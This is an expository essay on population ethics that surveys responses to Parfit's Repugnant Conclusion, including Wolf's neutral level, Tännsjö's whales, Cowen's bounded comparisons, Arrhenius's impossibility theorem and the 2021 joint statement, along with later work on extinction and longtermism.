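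Wolf's own test for the neutral level is to imagine that you know how well off any child you conceived would be. The neutral level is the level at which concern for the child's welfare would no longer give you a reason against conceiving it. Parents may want much more than a barely good life for their own children, so Wolf also suggests applying the test to someone else's child. When he imagines Z full of people whose lives pass this test, he no longer finds the conclusion repugnant.

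Tännsjö and Ryberg bring ordinary lives and lives in Z closer together by rating ordinary lives lower, and Wolf does so by setting a higher standard for a barely good life. Wolf disagrees with them about Parfit's own example. A hedonist like Tännsjö has to count a drab life as worth living if it contains slightly more happiness than unhappiness. Wolf counts such lives as bad, so he can agree with Parfit that the muzak-and-potatoes world is worse while accepting a conclusion about much better lives.

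Wolf also suggests that a life is barely good only if it is not repugnant to imagine innumerable people living at that level. This makes the conclusion acceptable by definition. The child test is better because we can apply it without first deciding what we think of Z.

Wolf's view implies what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. In one possible future, for every person who suffers and has a life not worth living, there are ten billion people whose lives are worth living but fall slightly short of the level at which lives add value. The Absurd Conclusion is that this future would be worse than one with no people at all. Wolf accepts it because he thinks that well-being matters for the people who have it, and that nobody misses out if happy people never exist.

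Wolf's application of the Misery Principle would commit him to something similar even with a low neutral level. He ranks an empty world above any world with even one marginally bad life, however many happy people that world contains. He therefore ranks it above the actual world. A high neutral level makes this harder to accept, because more lives then count as bad. Wolf suggests that values other than welfare, such as nobility and virtue, may explain why we want humanity to continue. Those values can give us reasons not to prefer an empty world, but they don't change his ranking by welfare.

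### Could our lives get much worse and still be worth living?

Holtug objected to Tännsjö that his own life could be significantly worse than it is and still be worth living. If an ordinary life is at +1, a loss of more than 1 should make it not worth living. Petersen gives the example of a man who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis. He takes up chess and darts, but they don't come close to making up for what he has lost. It seems wrong to conclude that his life is no longer worth living.

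Tännsjö answered that members of the Disabled People's Organisation always told him their lives had seemed meaningless just after an accident, but were no worse than before once they had adapted. Petersen accepts that this often happens, but not that it always does. He taught philosophy for a year at a day-care centre for mentally ill people. Everyone he talked to there said that therapy and medication made their lives worth living, but that their lives were still significantly worse than before they fell ill.

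Petersen's students are harder for Tännsjö to explain than people who adapt fully. People who adapt fully no longer have much worse lives, so they are not examples of the kind Holtug had in mind. The students, however, say their lives are both much worse and worth living. Tännsjö could say they remember their earlier lives as better than they were. In his 2021 essay, he allows for errors of memory but thinks it is difficult to be wrong about how happy we feel at the moment.

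Petersen also distinguishes two meanings of "barely worth living". It can mean that the total welfare of a whole life is just above neutral (the global interpretation) or that each day is (the local interpretation). On the local interpretation, a long life can contain a lot of welfare. If each day is worth 0.01, eighty years come to about 292. On the global interpretation, a life could be what Petersen calls a "beep-life", neutral except for one pleasant moment. Privileged lives are nothing like that, so Tännsjö's comparison works only for some Z worlds, such as those where large amounts of happiness and unhappiness nearly balance.

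### Comparing A with Z

Holtug and Arrhenius also object that Tännsjö makes the wrong comparison. The conclusion ranks Z above A, and showing that Z resembles our world does not settle whether A is better. Petersen quotes Arrhenius's version of the objection, which grants Tännsjö's claim about our lives. Suppose everyone alive today has very low positive welfare. We can either greatly increase the population at the same welfare level, or keep it the same size and give everyone very high welfare. Arrhenius thinks the second future is obviously better.

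Petersen, though a critic of Tännsjö, does not find it obvious. He imagines choosing between a drug that would make his seventy-year-old father very happy until the age of 120 and having a child with a privileged life. Many people would hesitate, but they may value having a child for reasons besides the child's welfare, so their hesitation is weak evidence about how to compare two whole populations.

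Tännsjö's claim that we cannot imagine life in A is meant to meet this objection. Parfit can't easily dismiss the claim, since he rejected Nozick's Utility Monster because we cannot imagine its life. But Petersen and Arrhenius reply that very high welfare is at least logically possible, and philosophers often test principles against merely possible cases. Such a life is also not very hard to imagine. In 2020 Tännsjö described ordinary people who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed and a third quite happy, for a lifetime total of +1. If they were happy during the depressed third too, their lives would be far better, and we can imagine that well enough.

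### Tännsjö's whales

In the same paper, Tännsjö proposes a principle of "unrestricted instantiation" for comparing A and Z directly: we should rely on the abstract intuition that A is better only if it holds for every concrete version of the two worlds. If the intuition depends on special features of some versions, we should discuss those features separately.

Tännsjö's main example fills A with ten billion blue whales. They are never hungry or worried and never fall into dreamless sleep, and each accumulates +1000 units of happiness over eighty years. Z contains billions and billions of the ordinary people just described, at +1 each. He doubts that we would still find it repugnant to rank Z above A. In another version, the people in A live much like those in Z but for many hundreds of years, while in Z one generation follows another. He thinks it is far from obvious that A is better in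 this version either.

The whale example shows that part of the original reaction comes from what the lives contain. Perfectionists can explain this, since Z now has human love and music and A does not. Tännsjö replies that this has nothing to do with large numbers, and that if higher pleasures matter more, we can give them extra weight in the sum and still accept the conclusion. He also considers the objection that we are prejudiced against animals, and answers that whales arouse strong sympathy. But readers may doubt that a whale's life could be a thousand times as good as theirs, and if so, they are not judging the example he describes.

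Tännsjö concedes that the conclusion is false if there is even one A world that no Z world could surpass. A critic can therefore drop the example of the whales and still say that no number of muzak-and-potatoes lives would be better than ten billion excellent human lives. Giving extra weight to higher pleasures does not answer this critic, because enough drab lives would still outweigh those pleasures.

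The demand that an intuition hold in every concrete case is also a problem for Tännsjö's own proof, which relies on the abstract judgement that levelling is an improvement when the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose. Many people would hesitate to accept this in Parfit's example, where levelling means that the world loses Mozart's music. Tännsjö could treat the loss of Mozart as a special feature and discuss it separately, but then his opponents can do the same with the whales.

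## Whether avoiding the conclusion is a fair test, and the book's later influence

### Cowen on unbounded comparisons

Someone who finds Z repugnant can still doubt that a moral theory has to avoid it. Cowen doubts this because Parfit first fixes how good a drab life is and then picks a population large enough to outweigh A. He compares this method with Pascal's Wager in a 2001 draft of *Resolving the repugnant conclusion*.

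The Wager usually involves an infinite reward, but a large enough finite one also works. Suppose belief lowers someone's welfare by 100 units and God has a one in a million chance of existing. Belief then has the higher expected welfare if heaven is worth more than 100 million units, and some finite heaven is large enough however great the loss and however small the chance. Cowen thinks that most philosophers reject the infinite version because the infinite payoff has too much influence on the result. If so, they should also be suspicious when an argument lets someone choose a finite number as large as they need, because that number can be made to outweigh any loss, just as an infinite one would.

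The comparison is imperfect. Pascal asks us to give up something certain for a tiny chance of something enormous, and we are suspicious partly because the chance is so small. Parfit's example involves no gamble, since everyone in Z would certainly exist.

Cowen then sets a maximum population before making any comparisons. Suppose it is forty trillion, and A has ten billion people at welfare 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. Forty trillion people at 0.3 have a total of 12,000 billion, so Z is still better on the total view. At 0.01 they have only 400 billion, so A is better. Z is better only if its welfare level is above 0.025. The limit therefore weakens Parfit's claim that there must be a better Z to the claim that there might be one.

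Cowen limits only which populations are compared, so every extra happy life in those populations keeps its full value. By contrast, a cap on how much welfare can contribute to the value of an outcome would make our own lives worth almost nothing if we discovered enough people on other planets.

Cowen still has to explain why drab lives should fall below the dividing line. He appeals to "modal interdependence", the idea that we judge what one life is worth partly by imagining billions like it, whether or not they exist. Imagining many children doesn't make any of them seem less special, but imagining a world full of mediocre hot dogs makes each one seem worth less. Cowen thinks muzak-and-potatoes lives are more like the hot dogs. If billions of them repel us, he argues, we should lower our estimate of each until the whole population no longer outweighs A.

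This gives people who don't already find Z repugnant no reason to prefer A, because the repugnance sets the value of the lives. It also makes that value depend on the length of the list. If the maximum were eighty trillion, the dividing line would be 0.0125, although nobody's life would have changed. Cowen admits he has no decisive argument for modal interdependence and claims only that it is a coherent way to avoid the conclusion while keeping mere addition and transitivity.

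### From better outcomes to right choices

In his chapter, Arrhenius argues that the paradoxes arise even when we ask what people ought to do, and not only when we try to rank whole populations. In their encyclopedia entry, Arrhenius, Tännsjö and Ryberg report that he recasts the mere addition argument in terms of choices, without assuming transitivity, and derives a moral dilemma in which every available action is wrong.

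A variation on Parfit's example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone can bring about A, B, or an improved A+ in which the original people are better off than in A and the extra people have lives worth living. Choosing A seems wrong because the improved A+ would be better for everyone in A and bad for nobody. Choosing the improved A+ seems wrong because B would benefit the worse-off a lot and harm the better-off only a little. Choosing B seems wrong because everyone in A would be happier than in B. Rachels can deny that "better than" is transitive, but he would still have to say which of these choices is permissible.

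One could reply that an act that is wrong when there are only two options need not be wrong when there is a third. That may avoid the dilemma, but one must then explain why the third option makes a difference. Cato, Harada and Oshitani later considered the related hope that the conclusion is less of a problem for deontologists, who deny that we always ought to produce the most welfare. They offer two impossibility results relevant to that hope.

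### What an impossibility theorem shows

An impossibility theorem in population ethics starts with a list of conditions that a ranking of populations should apparently meet. It then proves that no ranking can meet them all. If there is a correct ranking, at least one condition must be false, but the theorem doesn't show which. The Mere Addition Paradox is an informal example.

Earlier theorems included a condition that ruled out the Repugnant Conclusion. People who accept the conclusion, such as Tännsjö, could therefore drop that condition and keep the others. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaces the condition with a weaker one, based on avoiding what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population with excellent lives and any number of people with terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives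 and enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent one.

The total view implies this too. If ten billion people are in agony at welfare minus 100, adding more than 2,000 billion people at welfare 1 gives the combined population more total welfare than ten billion people at 100. Someone could accept the original conclusion but reject this one because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

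The theorem has five conditions, which in plain words are:

| Condition | What it requires | Same number of people in both populations? |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | A population of equally well-off people is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off than they are | Yes |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Raising enough people from barely good to very good lives can make up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off | Yes |
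| Non-Elitism | Gains to enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one better-off person | Yes |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Some group of people with bad lives is such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living | No |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives and any number of barely good ones | No |

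The last condition is slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because it also applies when there are other people the choice doesn't affect.

Much of the proof repeats small trades. Under Non-Elitism, one person may fall by one small step if enough worse-off people gain. Arrhenius applies this person by person and step by step until any number of people can fall from a high level to a middle one, provided that enough people rise to that level from below. He builds up the slight losses in General Non-Extreme Priority into large ones in a similar way.

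These repetitions require a finite number of small steps between any two welfare levels. Arrhenius argues that this assumption is harmless because, even if there are always further levels in between, we can choose a series with steps as small as we like. The philosopher Erik Carlson rejects the assumption. Anyone who thinks that no number of small losses could turn an excellent life into a drab one has a reason to agree with him.

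Accepting the original conclusion is therefore no longer enough to avoid the problem. A total utilitarian can still avoid it by rejecting Weak Quality Addition, but must then accept that enough drab lives could make up for any amount of agony. Tännsjö's defence of drab lives does not make this easier to accept, because the objection now concerns the terrible lives.

### Can we confine the doubts?

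In his postscript, Parfit hopes to confine the impossibility, and the scepticism it causes, to choices that affect how many people exist. He distinguishes these from choices that change who exists but not how many, and from choices that affect exactly the same people. He compares this to the problem of infinite amounts of happiness and suffering. It is very hard to find a theory that handles them, but this doesn't undermine our confidence in theories that handle finite amounts.

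Arrhenius's theorem makes it harder to justify confining the problem to comparisons between populations of different sizes, as Parfit wants to do. Three of the theorem's five conditions compare populations of the same size, and one of those could be the false one. To confine the problem, we would have to reject one of the other two conditions instead. Without an independent reason for that choice, it looks ad hoc.

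The analogy also makes the problem seem more remote than it is. We rarely have to choose between infinite amounts of happiness, but people decide whether to have children all the time, and many public policies change the size of the future population. Even if the quarantine succeeded, we would still lack a trustworthy theory for those decisions.

Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, gives a better reason not to let the doubts spread. He is answering a sceptical argument that he traces to several works by Arrhenius, including the 2004 chapter. The argument is that if even our most carefully considered moral beliefs contradict each other, perhaps we can't trust any of them. It would be as if someone had proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 were inconsistent. Arrhenius presents this as a threat to overcome and does not endorse scepticism.

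Moberger replies that an inconsistency doesn't always have this effect. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, we can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, yet we remain extremely good at identifying losing tickets. We also know in advance that our evidence about each ticket is inconclusive, so finding that one of the beliefs is false would not astonish us, whereas a contradiction in simple arithmetic would.

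He thinks the conditions in population ethics are more like beliefs about tickets. Each is a principle about all possible populations, so a few strange cases could make it false even if it is nearly true. Newton's mechanics turned out to be false, but this gave nobody a reason to doubt that apples fall. Similarly, a false principle about immense populations need not cast doubt on our judgements about particular, ordinary ones.

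Moberger also argues that some of the conditions were always open to doubt. He focuses on an earlier theorem of Arrhenius's, which requires a ranking to avoid a version of the original conclusion. Total utilitarians already reject that requirement, so learning that it is false would hardly leave us dumbfounded. He thinks the same is largely true of the other theorems, but this argument is less convincing against Weak Quality Addition, which many people who accept the original conclusion may want to keep. His point about sweeping principles does not depend on which condition is controversial.

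### Eight responses in the Stanford Encyclopedia

The book's editors and Arrhenius gave its debates a more widely accessible form in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry. The 2007 version of the entry sorts responses to the conclusion into eight kinds:

1. find a new way to add up welfare;
2. question how we measure and compare it;
3. count people's welfare differently depending on when or whether they exist;
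4. revise the idea of a life worth living;
5. reject transitivity;
6. appeal to other values;
7. accept that no satisfactory theory is possible;
8. accept the conclusion.

Most of the book's chapters fit on this list. Arrhenius, Tännsjö and Ryberg cite Persson's chapter alongside Rachels's when they discuss rejecting transitivity. They also cover several responses that the book's contributors did not adopt.

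One of these is to multiply average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a view of this kind, and Broome's formula with a floor is another. These views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but imply the Sadistic Conclusion. On Broome's formula, ten billion people at welfare 100 score 50. Adding ten billion more people at welfare 1 lowers the average to 50.5 and the score to about 34. Adding one person in agony at minus 100 instead would leave the score almost exactly at 50, so on this formula it would be better to add that person than the ten billion.

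Christoph Fehige responds by denying that any life has positive welfare. He thinks a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one has no positive value. If so, nobody could have the very good life that the Repugnant Conclusion describes, and the conclusion would never apply. But his view also implies that a year of complete satisfaction is better than a hundred years with a single frustrated preference.

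Fred Feldman appeals to desert. He supposes that everyone deserves 100 units of pleasure just for being a person. A life with exactly that much has a value of 200, while a life with only one unit has a value of minus 49, so Z is bad however large it is. Arrhenius objects that "other things equal" should mean that A and Z are equally good with respect to desert. In that case, Feldman's theory again ranks Z above A because Z's total is greater.

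The entry does not present accepting the conclusion as a full solution. It ends its discussion of this option by noting that other impossibility results do not require a theory to avoid the conclusion.

### The 2021 joint statement

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) go further in questioning the test in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion*. The 29 signatories include Tännsjö, Broome and Ng. They also include Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, three Oxford philosophers associated with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The signatories agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the conclusion gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other features matter and may be decisive.

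The signatories do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. They disagree about why a theory need not avoid it. Some think the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable, or read the impossibility theorems as arguments that the conclusion is true. Others think that theories that imply it may have the same implications as their rivals in every realistic case, or that "a life worth living" has no clear meaning outside a particular context.

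They also point out that theories famous for avoiding the conclusion can imply something just as repugnant when other people already exist. The average view, for example, holds that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. Suppose 1,000 billion people have already lived, at an average of minus 10. Adding ten billion people at 100 would raise the average to about minus 8.9, but adding 100,000 billion people at 1 would raise it to about 0.9. The average view therefore favours adding the people whose lives are barely worth living. This weakens the case for using Parfit's original example to choose between the two views.

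Ryberg did not sign the statement, and his 2004 argument that barely worthwhile lives are better than they sound was narrower and bolder than the statement. Zuber and colleagues mention that such lives may not be much worse than ours, but only as one of several reasons that some signatories accept and others reject, so a philosopher who thinks Ryberg is wrong about those lives and finds Z deeply repugnant could still sign.

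Some readers objected to issuing a joint statement at all. They complained that it contains little new argument and so relies mostly on other philosophers deferring to distinguished names. Nobody had surveyed the field, they added, and thirty equally distinguished people might have signed the opposite statement. They also argued that researchers have a professional interest in which questions receive attention. Defenders replied that joint statements about method are common in other disciplines, and that journals seldom republish old arguments, even when a field has ignored them.

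The number of signatures is some evidence that specialists do not all regard avoiding the conclusion as a requirement, and Moberger cites the statement for this purpose when he argues that the requirement is controversial. The number is no evidence about whether Z is better than A. Zuber and colleagues concede that Parfit might not have signed, but they note that late in his career he called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

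### Human extinction and longtermist writing

The joint statement shows little direct influence from the book and cites none of its chapters. Its signatories cite Tännsjö's 2002 article, rather than his chapter, when they suggest that we may wrongly imagine ourselves living in the populations we compare, and when they read the impossibility theorems as support for the conclusion. They also cite a 1996 article by Cowen. Tännsjö also refers readers to the 2002 article in his 2021 essay on human extinction.

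In that essay, he argues that humanity's survival matters because future people would have happy lives. He opposes pessimists, who think life is not worth living, and deep ecologists, who value the variety of species. He also opposes "actualists", who think only people who exist at some time matter morally. Actualists can say that humanity must end eventually, that nobody will be left to complain, and that all we need is a happy ending.

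Tännsjö argues against actualism by imagining that he must create one of two people, A or B, who would be equally miserable. Under actualism, if he creates A, then A has a complaint and B, who never exists, does not count, so he should have created B. By the same reasoning, if he creates B, he should have created A.

Tännsjö also criticises Ord, who agrees with him that extinction would be terrible. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord compares extinction to an early death, which makes a person's life worse by shortening it. Tännsjö replies that this comparison presupposes a total view, unless the human species matters in itself. Ord also appeals to humanity's vast potential, but Tännsjö thinks that what matters is what would have happened if we had survived, not what could have happened. He concludes that the only reasonable course is to adopt a total view and accept the Repugnant Conclusion with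 it. He takes the stakes so seriously that he would accept a global despotism if nothing else could stop global heating in time.

Tännsjö's claim that there is no other way to care about extinction is too strong. On Broome's formula, a larger number of equally happy people always has a higher score, so cutting humanity's future short is a loss, yet the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. But the formula also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which Tännsjö finds absurd. On a critical-level view, survival could also be good, but only if future lives were well above neutral. If most people have their heads "just above the water", as Tännsjö believes, their existence might be a loss on such a view.

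Knutsson (2024), in *Answers in population ethics were published long ago*, rejects the idea that every theory has intolerable implications. He thinks Wolf was largely right to rank outcomes first by how much misery they contain, citing Wolf's chapter along with two earlier papers. Knutsson goes further than Wolf by denying that positive welfare exists, and he holds that the best possible population is zero.

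He is not troubled by most of Arrhenius's theorems, because he rejects their assumption that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's suffering. In the 2011 theorem, this means rejecting General Non-Extreme Priority. Someone who shares Wolf's concern about misery could also reject it without denying that happiness is good.

Knutsson also complains that introductions to the subject by Ord, MacAskill and others sympathetic to longtermism leave out Wolf and Fehige. He says they treat the Repugnant Conclusion as the main objection to the total view, and omit the Very Repugnant Conclusion or put it in the notes. He suspects advocacy, arguing that people who want vast future populations have a motive to make the total view look more attractive. Knutsson himself advocates the opposing view, and a motive does not show that anyone acted on it. But his complaint about emphasis has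 merit whatever the motive. A reader who decides that drab lives are not so bad has answered Parfit's original objection, but still has to decide whether enough of them could make up for lives of agony.
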